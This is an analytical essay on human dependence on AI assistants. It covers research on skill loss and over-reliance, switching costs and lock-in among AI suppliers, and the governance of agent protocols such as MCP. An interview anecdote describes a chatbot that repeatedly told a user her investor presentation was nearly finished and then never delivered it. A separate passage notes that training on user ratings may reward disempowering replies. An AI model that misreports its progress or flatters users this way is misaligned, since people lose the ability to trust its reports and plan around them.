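|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
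| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with a few questions, then handed everything over | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for faults | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

Some people evidently learned a good deal while using AI. But the groups are tiny, and participants chose how to work, so the table does not prove that asking for explanations improves learning. People who wanted to understand Trio would have asked more questions and might have done well anyway.

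The trial lasted about an hour and the quiz came straight afterwards, so the results do not show what people remembered a month later. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger effect with agents, though they did not test this, because someone who hands over a whole task doesn't even have to think about how to word each question. Anthropic sells AI for programming, so the main finding runs against its commercial interest and is less likely to be a result of the company's involvement.

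In the first pilot study, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in the second, after stricter warnings. They seem to have been reluctant to work unaided, though paid online workers also have an obvious reason to save effort. In other online studies, too, people in the group "without AI" may be using it.

In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao compared their records on Codeforces, which does not enforce any limit on AI, with the entry lists of two international contests that forbid AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns fit the idea that people who use AI alongside practice get into the supervised contests, while people who use it in place of practice do not. Yao did not assign anyone to use AI in a particular way, so the two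 groups may have differed from the start. The study does support the practical point that two programmers can produce equally good work with AI but have very different skills. An employer can compare those skills only by testing the programmers without AI.

Not every study finds a loss of skill. Shen and Tamkin cite work by Wu and colleagues in which AI improved people's writing while they used it, but the improvement did not carry over to tasks they then did alone.

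### Accepting wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026) studied over-reliance in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, using puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first of three experiments, 121 people attempted seven puzzles alone, while another 238 could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random. People without the assistant got 45.8% right. Those with the assistant got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong.

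Participants consulted the assistant on just over half of the puzzles. When it gave them a wrong answer, they gave that answer too 79.8% of the time. That figure overstates the assistant's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of first, so some participants would have given them anyway. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

The same figures also give a reason to use the assistant. It was wrong about half the time, yet people with access to it got about 51% of the puzzles right, more than people working alone. If people used it the same way however reliable it was, access would raise average accuracy as long as the assistant was right more than about 36% of the time. Real assistants are right far more often than that on many tasks.

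People with access to the assistant rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without it. Their confidence did not fall significantly when they received more wrong answers, so they may not have noticed the errors and would then have had no reason to start checking.

In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle made people less accurate but hardly changed how often they adopted the assistant's wrong answers. In the third, Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right, but wrong answers from the assistant still reduced accuracy.

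Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where the person has decided what to calculate and why. The experiments don't fully establish that difference, since someone who finds a puzzle hard may reasonably decide that the assistant is more likely to be right, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring can be the best choice. The experiments also took place in single sessions, so they measure over-reliance, not skill loss. Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where both researchers work, presents their theory that AI is now as influential in decisions as intuition and deliberation, but experiments with seven puzzles and a rigged assistant cannot support such a broad claim.

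The finding fits Yang's experiment, in which most people who received an altered letter sent it. Some interface features can make people more likely to check, though these features usually require more effort from the user.

### Personal decisions in conversations with Claude

Many of the questions people ask an assistant, unlike puzzles, have no correct answer. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude website from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead people to believe something false, adopt a moral judgement that was not their own, or act against their own values.

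One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe.

| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort a person's beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a person had actually adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a person had actually acted against their own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |
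| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about health and wellness | About 5% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | Under 1% |

In one pattern, people repeatedly asked Claude for romantic messages and appeared to send them word for word. Some later regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The researchers also rated reliance and found it severe in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. In these, people wrote that they could not get through the day without the assistant. This is some evidence that people are reluctant to act unaided, but it is based on what they wrote, not on a test of whether they could manage.

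Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the company supplied the conversations and the models that rated them. The research required such access, so outsiders cannot repeat it on the same data. The researchers published the instructions they gave the models and compared the ratings with human ones. More than 95% were within one level of the human rating, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. When cases occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, even a low rate of false alarms could account for much of the total. The study probably also missed some cases, because people who act on bad advice often don't come back to report it. The researchers consider their figures for actual harm a lower limit.

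Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. A company that trains its models to earn good ratings could therefore make the problem worse without intending to. Between late 2024 and late 2025, such conversations also became more common among those that users rated. The researchers do not know why, but a change in who submits ratings could explain it.

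Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, offer an explanation of why people keep using assistants that disappoint them. They visited and interviewed 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore in 2025, nearly all daily users of chatbots. They define agency as the ability to take meaningful action in the world. Most participants felt that AI had given them more agency, and this feeling often mattered more to them than accuracy.

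An American business owner asked a chatbot for a presentation to investors. It repeatedly assured her that the work was nearly finished, but ten hours before the meeting it had failed to deliver, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she believed it had helped her with more important things, including leaving a religious cult. A father in Singapore used a chatbot to learn enough about autism to judge the clinicians treating his son. If he did learn to judge them, his ability to act increased in an important way.

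The same people often worried about losing abilities. One man had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum. People with unstable lives perceived the largest gains, and they also tended to rely on AI for more sensitive matters.

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, led and helped fund the study. Beacock and colleagues deliberately chose enthusiastic users, so the study does not show how common these feelings are. They also acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory. The interviews do show that people can think about an assistant's errors and still decide to keep it. Telling such users that AI makes mistakes will probably change little, because they already know.

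### Autonomy surrender, an untested theory

*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) combines skill loss and reluctance to act unaided in a single theory called autonomy surrender. In this theory, people hand over small pieces of thinking without noticing what they lose, and beyond a certain threshold they find it much harder to take the work back. A person reaches the final stage, "preference inversion", only when they prefer to leave the task to AI, can no longer do it to the required standard, and deny or play down the loss.

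Margondai and colleagues rely on earlier research and did not run an experiment. They cite the Polish colonoscopy study and research in which people who had relied more on satellite navigation had poorer spatial memory when they had to find their own way. They fairly describe such evidence as "convergent rather than conclusive". It suggests that unused skills fade, which psychologists already knew, whereas the threshold is a new claim.

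A proposed test of the theory would follow matched groups with and without AI over a long period and regularly have both work unaided. If the theory is right, performance should hold up at first as people delegate more, then drop sharply past a threshold. A steady decline over the whole range would refute the threshold and fit a simple fading of skills instead. Researchers would have to analyse each person separately, because sharp drops at different times can average out to a smooth decline for the group.

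The test needs some changes before it could settle the question. People forget many things quickly at first and then more slowly, so researchers should compare the threshold with that kind of curve as well as with a straight line. They should also assign AI at random where they can, because people who choose to use it may differ from those who do not. A harder problem is that every unaided test gives people some practice, so tests frequent enough to locate a sudden drop may also prevent it.

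### A small fall in average accuracy

As an invented example, suppose a tool is available 99% of the time and gives the right answer 98% of the time. Because they have used it for years, people who once got 90% right by themselves now get only 75% right without it. Their average accuracy is still 0.99 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.75, or about 97.8%, so an employer might not notice the loss.

| For every 10,000 decisions | Mistakes with the tool | Mistakes without it | Average accuracy |
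|---|---|---|---|
| People never use the tool | 0 | 1,000 | 90% |
| People use the tool and keep their skill | 198 | 10 | 97.9% |
| People use the tool and lose skill | 198 | 25 | 97.8% |

The tool is worth having because it prevents far more mistakes than skill loss adds. But average accuracy is almost useless for detecting skill loss, since it would still be about 97% even if people became completely unable to do the task. The harm comes at the rare times when the tool is down and people now get one decision in four wrong instead of one in ten.

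How much that matters depends on whether the tool fails for everyone at once. If 10,000 people each make one such decision a day and the tool fails for different people at different times, about 100 of them have to manage without it on any given day, and they make 25 mistakes. If it fails for everyone at once on three or four days a year, they make 2,500 mistakes on each of those days. The yearly total is the same, but the mistakes may be harder to correct when they happen together. If colleagues and support staff can correct 1,200 mistakes a day, they could correct all of the 1,000 that people would make on such a day if they had kept their skills, but they would leave 1,300 of the 2,500 uncorrected.

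The example so far assumes that nobody checks the tool's answers. Suppose instead that skilled people would catch half of its 198 mistakes, while people who have lost skill would catch a fifth, close to the share of wrong answers that Shaw and Nave's participants rejected. Skill loss would then add about 59 uncaught mistakes while the tool is working, roughly four times the 15 mistakes it adds during outages, so an employer who prepares only for outages would leave most of the harm unaddressed.

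### The calculator objection

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, and later generations had similar fears about calculators. Most people can no longer do long division quickly, but few are worse off for it, so it is reasonable to ask why AI should be different.

Margondai and colleagues distinguish AI from calculators for three reasons. A calculator takes over one limited function, whereas AI can take over judgement. Companies design many AI products, unlike calculators, to maximize use. An assistant can also learn its user's habits, so it gets better at a task while the user gets less practice.

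The first reason is the strongest. The second depends on the product, because a company that sells a speaker once but pays for every request has a reason to limit use. Margondai and colleagues concede that the third does not apply to systems that remember nothing about their users. All three reasons concern AI in general, but people need to decide about particular skills. Sharma and colleagues would count a lost skill as disempowering only if a person needs it to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to them or to act accordingly. In their example, someone who has satellite navigation and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill without losing power over their life.

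That test leaves out what happens when the tool fails. A calculator is safe to depend on partly because it works without a server, gives the same answer every time, and is cheap and easy to replace with one from another maker. A person who can estimate will also notice most typing mistakes. People can safely let a skill lapse if they can still spot the tool's mistakes and have either another tool or enough time to relearn the skill. Margondai and colleagues note that relearning is much faster than learning for the first time, but a doctor in the middle of an examination has no time to relearn.

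Applied to ordinary tasks, this usually means letting part of a skill go and keeping the rest:

| Task | Can usually lapse | Worth keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Long division by hand | Estimating whether an answer is about the right size |
| Finding the way | Memorising routes | Reading signs and a map, and noticing when the app is wrong |
| Programming | Remembering exact commands | Reading code and finding faults |
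| Letters and messages | Spelling and layout | Knowing what one wants to say and checking that the draft says it |
| Colonoscopy | Little, while doctors still do some examinations without AI | Searching carefully and recognising adenomas |

The programming row follows Shen and Tamkin, who expect writing code from memory to matter less but consider finding faults crucial for supervising AI. In their study, the group using AI fell furthest behind at finding faults. People who don't deliberately practise the skills they need to check a tool may therefore lose them, along with the skills they can do without.

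Not everyone has to keep every skill. A household needs one person who can work the heating by hand, and a company needs enough programmers who can repair its software without AI. Some people cannot rely on practice. Someone who cannot see a screen, for example, has no unaided way of reading it to practise, so they need a second tool that does not fail at the same time as the first.

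## Switching costs and lock-in

People who depend on an assistant can keep a second one in reserve or move to a better one, but both take work. A switching cost is the money, time, data and learning a user gives up by moving to another product. Lock-in occurs when switching costs keep users with a product they would otherwise leave, so someone who stays for ten years because they like the product is not locked in.

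### What a user has to replace

An assistant usually becomes harder to leave the longer people use it, because they add more information and set up more automations. Many assistants store facts about their users, such as a nut allergy or a preferred tone for e-mails. A new assistant starts without these facts, and the user may not remember everything they told the old one. Automations are harder to replace, because each maker offers different triggers and actions. Google could not carry every Assistant routine over to Gemini in full, even though it makes both. Some lamps, locks and thermostats may not work with the new assistant, so the user would have to replace them.

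Organisations face further switching costs. Employees need time to learn a new tool, and they work more slowly in the meantime. Companies also write instructions for a model, called prompts, and adjust them until the model does a job reliably. They can copy these prompts to another model in seconds, but that model may respond differently, so they have to test the prompts again.

A subscription that combines an assistant with other products adds another cost. Farrell and Klemperer (2001), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of the economic theory, use the term "shopping costs" for the added cost to a buyer of getting products from different suppliers instead of one. Someone who has Copilot as part of Microsoft 365 gets it inside Word and Excel, on the same bill. A rival assistant would be an extra bill, so its advantage over Copilot would have to be worth its full price to the user, unless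 the user could save money by moving to a plan without Copilot.

### When moving is worth it

Paul Klemperer, an economist at Oxford, developed much of the theory of switching costs. As a basic rule, if a rival product is worth v more each month and the user expects to keep it for T months, switching makes sense when v × T is greater than the switching cost, S.

Suppose a rival assistant is worth £5 a month more to a user than their current one, or £120 over 24 months. Switching would take 15 hours, which the user values at £20 each, so the switching cost is £300 and the user stays. Spread over 24 months, that cost is £12.50 a month, so the current supplier could raise its price by up to £7.50 a month before the user would gain by leaving.

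If the user can export their data, the work falls to 3 hours, or £60. Moving then leaves them £60 better off, and the current supplier would have to improve its offer by £2.50 a month to keep them.

The decision changes at six hours, so a partial export helps only if it gets the work below that. It depends on where the hours go, as in this invented breakdown:

| Task | Hours by hand | Hours with a full export |
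|---|---|---|
| Restoring memory and preferences | 2 | 0 |
| Rebuilding automations | 6 | 0.5 |
| Reconnecting devices | 4 | 0 |
| Adapting saved prompts | 1 | 0.5 |
| Learning the new assistant | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 3 |

Exporting only the memory would leave the user with 13 hours of work, worth £260, so they would stay. They would switch only if the export covered both automations and devices.

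An hour of setup also matters more to some people than to others. A hobbyist who enjoys setting up devices may not mind it. Someone who cannot reach the lamps may have to pay a helper, so the people who benefit most from voice control may also pay the most to switch.

Even when moving is worthwhile, people put it off. *Procrastination Markets* (2021) predicts that consumers who procrastinate often fail to switch to better options after signing up, and so put little pressure on prices. In the example with data export, waiting another month costs only £5, while the three hours of work would spoil this weekend. If the user delays for a year, the remaining 12 months are worth £60, the same as the cost of moving, so the user no longer gains by switching.

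### Low prices first, higher prices later

*Competition when Consumers have Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1995) describes the choice facing a company whose customers find it hard to leave. The company can set a low price to win more customers, or a high price to profit from those it already has. When companies can start with a low price and raise it later, the result is a pattern economists call "bargains followed by ripoffs".

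That pattern does not always leave customers worse off overall. If a supplier expects to earn an extra £300 from each user later, competition may force it to give away up to £300 in initial discounts. Farrell and Klemperer accept that this can work well in simple models, but give several reasons why it often fails. Early buyers may not think ahead, prices that start low and then rise distort how much people buy, and companies waste resources on making their products incompatible.

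Switching costs have a less certain effect on prices when a company has to charge old and new customers the same. It can earn more from existing customers by raising the price, but a lower price would attract more new ones. *Bargains Followed by Bargains* offers a theory of how switching costs can make such markets more competitive. Farrell and Klemperer think higher prices are more likely, particularly when companies create switching costs on purpose. In a later version of their survey, they conclude that companies probably choose incompatibility too often and favour public policy that encourages compatibility.

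Microsoft's price rise in Australia fits the theory. The increase was small compared with the work of moving documents out of Office and changing habits, so Microsoft could expect most subscribers to stay whether or not they wanted Copilot. But the price rise does not prove the theory, because Microsoft also added a product that some subscribers wanted.

### OpenAI's plan to leave Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI. It became popular partly because developers could choose between models from several companies, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). In June 2026 SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion. The purchase gave Cursor the same owner as Grok, which competes with OpenAI's models.

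SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the end date. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the contract allowed OpenAI to cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership, and that OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for. Until the end date, Cursor would keep its existing OpenAI models but get no new ones, including Astra.

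OpenAI's stated reason was that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. It alleged that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk took over, and noted that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated its terms of service. *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), from the market research firm IDC, identifies the risk as distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Cursor handles many answers from OpenAI's models, and its new owner could have used them to improve Grok. IDC stresses that nobody had accused Cursor itself of this. It also points out that OpenAI stood to gain, because developers would no longer have been able to use its models in Cursor, a leading competitor to OpenAI's own coding agent, Codex. OpenAI could have had both motives, and the effect on developers would have been the same.

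Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, put OpenAI's share of Cursor's user traffic at about 5%. He had an interest in making the loss of OpenAI's models look small, and the figure doesn't show how many people used them. A developer who used an OpenAI model only for the hardest problems would add little to the traffic but could miss the model badly.

Those developers had four main substitutes. OpenAI described the first three on its help page, and *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (Tom's Guide, 2026) added the fourth.

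| Substitute | What it would keep | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| An account with OpenAI, connected to Cursor by a key | OpenAI models for chat and agent work on the developer's own computer | Autocomplete, automatic choice of model, agents in the cloud, automations and Cursor's command-line tool |
| An account with a cloud company that sells OpenAI models | The same | The same, and possibly some model settings |
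| OpenAI's Codex extension | An OpenAI agent in a separate panel of the editor | OpenAI models in Cursor's own features |
| Another company's model | All of Cursor's features | OpenAI models |

The first option would also have meant a second bill, because neither a Cursor nor a ChatGPT subscription covers requests made with an API key. It was not always reliable either. A user complained on Cursor's forum that the setting kept switching itself off (*OpenAI API key keeps toggling off on its own*), and someone replied that this was a known issue with no dependable workaround.

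OpenAI did not cut off Cursor's access, and on 12 November extended it without setting a new end date. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX then renamed the editor Grok Build, and that OpenAI and SpaceX announced a new agreement on 2 December. The editor now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. Developers therefore did not need any of the substitutes for OpenAI's older models, though those who wanted Astra before December did need one if OpenAI kept to its August statement.

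OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays guesses by TechCrunch, such as that OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public. The agreement includes stronger protections for OpenAI's models and their outputs, but the article notes that the companies have published almost no detail about these protections. So nobody outside the companies can tell whether the dispute could return, and developers have no more say over it than they had in August.

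The case is better evidence of dependence on a contract between two suppliers than of lock-in to a model. Most Cursor users could have picked another model from the same menu. They were more tied to the editor, because some of its features accept only models that Cursor supplies. The threat alone also caused unnecessary work for anyone who spent October moving to another tool, because the cutoff never happened.

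### When a model goes away

In June 2025, while OpenAI was trying to buy Windsurf, another code editor, Anthropic sharply restricted Windsurf's supply of Claude models with less than a week's notice. Many Windsurf users who wanted Claude then had to connect their own Anthropic accounts. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and Anthropic restored access after another company bought Windsurf in July. IDC contrasts this with Anthropic's continued support for Cursor, and suggests that Anthropic may have been more accommodating to Cursor because it uses SpaceX's computing capacity.

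A company can also retire a model from its own product. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, until then the default model in ChatGPT, from the menu. Many users complained that GPT-5 had a different tone or did not work well with their existing task setups. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It removed the model again on 13 February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

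Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, so even 0.1% of them is hundreds of thousands of people. The figure may also understate demand, because free users could no longer select GPT-4o. Even so, OpenAI could reasonably retire a model that few people used. People complained in August mainly because OpenAI hadn't warned them.

When a supplier retires a model, customers who have not decided to switch suppliers must still do part of the work of switching, because they have to adapt and test their prompts again. This reduces the additional work of leaving. If a company must spend a month testing its prompts on the supplier's new model anyway, it can test a rival's model at the same time.

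### What can move between assistants

Stored facts are now fairly easy to move between assistants. Since October 2025, Anthropic has let users import memory into Claude. The user pastes a prompt written by Anthropic into the old assistant, which lists what it has stored, and then pastes that list into Claude. Google added a similar import to Gemini in March 2026, along with the option to import a file of past conversations from another service.

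The old assistant's list may be incomplete or wrong, so the user should read it before passing it on. Anthropic called its import tool experimental and warned that Claude might not take in everything. Even a perfect list would save only two of the 15 hours in the example. Google and Anthropic also had a commercial reason to build these tools, since both were trying to win users from ChatGPT, but a company has less reason to help its own users leave.

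Programmers can take more with them when they switch, because many coding assistants read their instructions from ordinary text files. *Migrating from Cursor to Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) recommends keeping a project's specification, plan, progress and notes in four such files, which Codex reads when it starts work and another assistant could read too. OpenAI's Codex app can also import some settings from Anthropic's Claude Code. But Vaughan found no equivalent in Codex's command-line version for Cursor's autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types. A common solution is to run Codex inside Cursor, which keeps the autocomplete but means using both products.

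Lamps and locks that support Matter, a connection standard shared by the main makers, can work with several assistants at once. The routines that control them usually don't transfer, so a household that connects its lamps to a new assistant may still have to rebuild its bedtime routine by hand.

Permissions do not transfer to a new assistant either, but this restriction protects the user. If an assistant could pass on its access to a user's e-mail and bank account, an attacker could use the same mechanism to gain that access. Approving each connection again takes time, but it lets users drop the ones they no longer need.

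### Competition, and the layers it leaves locked

Competition between models is strong. In July 2026 SpaceX released Grok 4.5, which Musk described as comparable to Anthropic's Opus models but faster and cheaper. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it was available in Cursor on all plans the same day, though not in the European Union. A developer who already used Cursor could try it in a few clicks. This competition limits what a model company can charge, but the developer still depends on the editor, which holds their automations and settings.

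Prices have also fallen. In August 2025, Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $75 per million output tokens for Opus 4.1. Quartz (2026) lists the newer Opus 4.8 at $5 and $25, and OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna at $1 and $6. Existing customers benefit from these cuts as much as new ones, which would be surprising if model companies were exploiting locked-in customers.

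But cheaper models do little to reduce lock-in to a bundle. Switching depends on the difference between two products, so if every supplier cuts its price by £5 a month, the user in the example still gains only £5 a month by moving. The model prices are also those charged to developers. People who get AI as part of a subscription or a device may see none of the saving, and Microsoft's Australian subscribers paid more after it added Copilot.

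Common connection standards make it easier to link an assistant to other software. With the best known, the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic created and later gave to a foundation, a company can build one connection and offer it to several assistants. OpenAI, for example, lets Claude Code and Cursor use its server for developer documentation, but the versions for those tools leave out a Codex-specific connector to its developer platform. A standard cannot make a company offer every function to its rivals, and it does not move an assistant's memory of a user, or the user's automations, to another assistant. Some users have legal rights to their data or to change cloud providers, but rival assistants on Android still lack some of the access that Gemini has.

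Using several model suppliers better protects a company against losing one of them. According to Business Today's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* (2026), losing OpenAI's future models would hurt Cursor less than it would hurt a platform built around a single provider. Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it would add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. The drawback, according to IDC, is that a tool that relies on other companies' models is exposed to changes in their prices, access and alliances. A company that makes both the model and the tool avoids this exposure and can fit the two together more closely, but its users have less choice.

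The effect on lock-in depends on who can choose between suppliers. Amazon can replace one of the models behind Alexa+ without asking its customers. This makes Amazon less dependent on any one model company, but its customers are as tied to Alexa as before. According to *China shuts down Manus acquisition*, OpenAI may now sell its models through Amazon's and other companies' clouds as well as Microsoft's. A business can therefore change cloud providers and keep the same model, but this does not help if OpenAI retires the model.

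A second AI supplier costs money because the company has to test its prompts on both models and repeat the tests when either one changes. Suppose this costs £10,000 a year, and losing the only supplier without preparation would cost £100,000. The second supplier is then worth paying for if the chance of that loss is more than 10% a year. A small firm with a few simple prompts could prepare much more cheaply by keeping them in plain text and trying them on another model once or twice a year.

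## Collective dependence and who can contest the rules

A firm that keeps its prompts in plain text is better protected against losing a supplier, but it has no say over which functions suppliers offer or which products may connect to them. Users can usually influence those decisions only as a group, and each user may have a good reason to leave the group.

Suppose a million people use a filter that volunteers maintain, and a company then offers a better one. Moving is worth £10 a year to each person. Each departure also weakens the volunteer filter as a check on the company, which costs every other user £0.00002 a year. The person who leaves doesn't bear that cost, and it is too small for anyone else to notice. But if all million people move, the costs add up to £20 a year each, so everyone is £10 a year worse off. If each departure cost the others a quarter as much, everyone would be £5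 a year better off. These figures are invented. The value of an alternative is hard to measure in practice because people may notice its absence only when they want to object to something.

### Four older tools that acted for their users

Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, look for this pattern in the history of ad blockers, spam filters, robo-advisers (which invest people's savings automatically) and recommender systems (which choose what people see on sites such as YouTube). They examine three sites of control:

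- what an agent runs on, such as servers, browsers and connections to other software;
- what it can know about its user and the world;
- what it optimises for.

The choices built into a shopping agent would include which shops it can reach, which prices it can see, and whether it looks for the lowest price or the highest commission. Gamba and colleagues argue that companies and industry bodies tend to turn such choices into technical settings that users can no longer challenge together, which they call depoliticisation. In their account, users can keep challenging these choices only if they can see enough to judge a tool, have infrastructure the company does not control, and have a formal way to contest decisions.

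| | Could outsiders see enough to judge? | Could they run an alternative? | Could they contest decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad blockers | Yes. Anyone can see which addresses supply advertisements. | Yes, until Chrome changed its rules for extensions. They still can in Firefox. | Yes, for volunteer lists, but not for Chrome's own advertising standard. |
| Spam filters | Yes, until filtering came to depend on large providers' data. | Yes, but the alternatives became less effective. | Yes, for public blocklists. Later, a closed industry forum set the standards. |
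| Recommender systems | No. The platforms hold the data. | No. | No. |
| Robo-advisers | In part, after EU rules exposed how firms classify clients. | No. | Yes, through financial regulators. |

The robo-adviser case suggests that a formal way to contest decisions is not enough. After the EU rules took effect in 2018, firms kept much of their discretion by building it into questionnaires and default portfolios. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed conflict-of-interest rules for the algorithms, then withdrew them in 2025 after the industry objected.

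### The redesign of Chrome extensions

Early ad blockers relied on shared lists of advertising addresses. Volunteers maintained the main one, EasyList, in public, and anyone who disagreed with an entry could copy the list and change it. Browsers let extensions (small add-on programs) inspect and cancel any request a web page made.

In 2019 Google announced Manifest V3, a new set of requirements for Chrome extensions. An extension now has to give Chrome its blocking rules in advance. Chrome applies them itself and limits their number and complexity. This reduced what all ad blockers could do, although Google did not ban any of them.

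Google's reasons were security and performance. A malicious extension could abuse the power to inspect every request, and a browser can apply fixed rules faster than an extension can run its own code. Gamba and colleagues report evidence for the performance argument. About 90% of EasyList's request-blocking rules went unused in typical browsing, and mistakes in the list could last for weeks or months.

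They reply that Google could have chosen other designs and, as the largest seller of advertising, had an interest in the outcome. Firefox kept the old interface, and the ad blocker uBlock Origin still works fully there. This shows that a browser can keep the interface, but not that doing so is equally safe. Developers also disagree about how much blocking ability they lost in Chrome. The change itself is well documented, but its practical effect and Google's motive are less certain.

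A Chrome user can switch to Firefox, but that changes only their own browser. Gamba and colleagues estimate that Firefox with uBlock Origin accounts for a single-digit percentage of browsing.

Chrome also blocks some advertisements itself, and has done so worldwide since 2019. It follows standards from the Coalition for Better Ads, which Google founded with publishers and advertising associations. People who had never installed an ad blocker benefited without doing anything. But consumer groups and the volunteers behind the filter lists had no formal representation in the coalition, so they could not contest its definition of an acceptable advertisement.

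### Spam filters

In the late 1990s, e-mail administrators began to share blocklists, databases of computers known to send spam. Volunteer organisations such as Spamhaus and SpamCop maintained them. Any mail operator could use the lists, and a blocked sender could look up the criteria and ask for removal. But some lists blocked whole ranges of addresses, which shut out innocent senders who shared a region or provider with spammers.

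From the mid-2000s, spammers sent their messages through large networks of hijacked home computers. Big e-mail providers responded with classifiers, programs that learn to recognise spam by analysing many customers' messages. These worked better than blocklists and improved with more data, so small operators could not keep up. Senders get no explanation from the classifiers when a message fails to arrive. The industry now coordinates its standards in a forum called M3AAWG, which restricts membership and does not publish its proceedings.

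Ordinary users clearly benefited, because much less spam reaches their inboxes, but small independent senders find it harder to reach those inboxes and to learn why a message didn't arrive. Gamba and colleagues accept that classifiers may have replaced blocklists because they coped better with spammers' changing tactics, but argue that this explanation leaves out people's loss of the ability to challenge the criteria. They concede that their cases do not settle whether cleaner inboxes required that loss. Some secrecy is justified, since spammers could use published criteria to evade a filter, but a provider could keep its criteria secret and still offer legitimate senders an appeal.

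Spam is also the only one of the four cases in which users clearly gained individually while losing power as a group. In Chrome, some users gained and others lost, and users of recommender systems never had the power. Gamba and colleagues derived their three conditions from these same cases, so the cases cannot test them. A technology whose rules are still taking shape would be a better test.

### Who governs the Model Context Protocol

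Gamba and colleagues apply their conditions to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common way to connect AI models to tools. Its specification defines what counts as a tool and how an agent gets permission to use data. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and donated it in December 2025 to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the non-profit Linux Foundation. By then, developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 97 million times a month, according to the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2025).

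Gamba and colleagues claim that users and public-interest groups have no formal standing in this arrangement, and that membership tier decides outcomes. The foundation's documents support the first claim but only part of the second.

The Agentic AI Foundation reserves a board seat for each of up to eight Platinum members, who pay at least $350,000. Gold members pay at least $200,000 and share one elected seat. Approved non-profits, universities and government bodies can join free as Associates, but they get no vote or board seat. Individual users cannot become members. In July 2026, the foundation's *Governing Board* page listed eight people: seven from Platinum companies and one, from Shopify, who represents the Gold members.

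The board controls the foundation's budget, membership and choice of new projects, but MCP's own maintainers control its technical direction. Under the Model Context Protocol's governance rules, the Core Maintainers vote on proposals, and two Lead Maintainers can veto the result. Maintainers serve as individuals and no company has a reserved place, so a company's membership tier does not decide which changes go into MCP.

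Companies still have influence through their employees. Nick Cooper of OpenAI is both a board member and a Core Maintainer. Nalley (2026), the board's chair, identifies two other members of the eight-person maintainers' group as Anthropic staff in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*. The arrangement also gives users no additional power. Lead Maintainers appoint the Core Maintainers, only Lead Maintainers can propose changes to the governance rules, and those rules give users no way to appeal a decision that harms them. Anyone can propose a change to MCP, and the maintainers must record their decisions and reasons. A consumer group can therefore follow decisions and argue for changes, but it cannot vote.

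Gamba and colleagues also find no public-interest mandate that binds the board. The Agentic AI Foundation describes its purpose as advancing "the public interest in agentic AI innovation", but that phrase does not settle whose interests come first when they conflict. By contrast, Gamba and colleagues note that the Internet Architecture Board directs that protocol decisions should favour end users in such conflicts.

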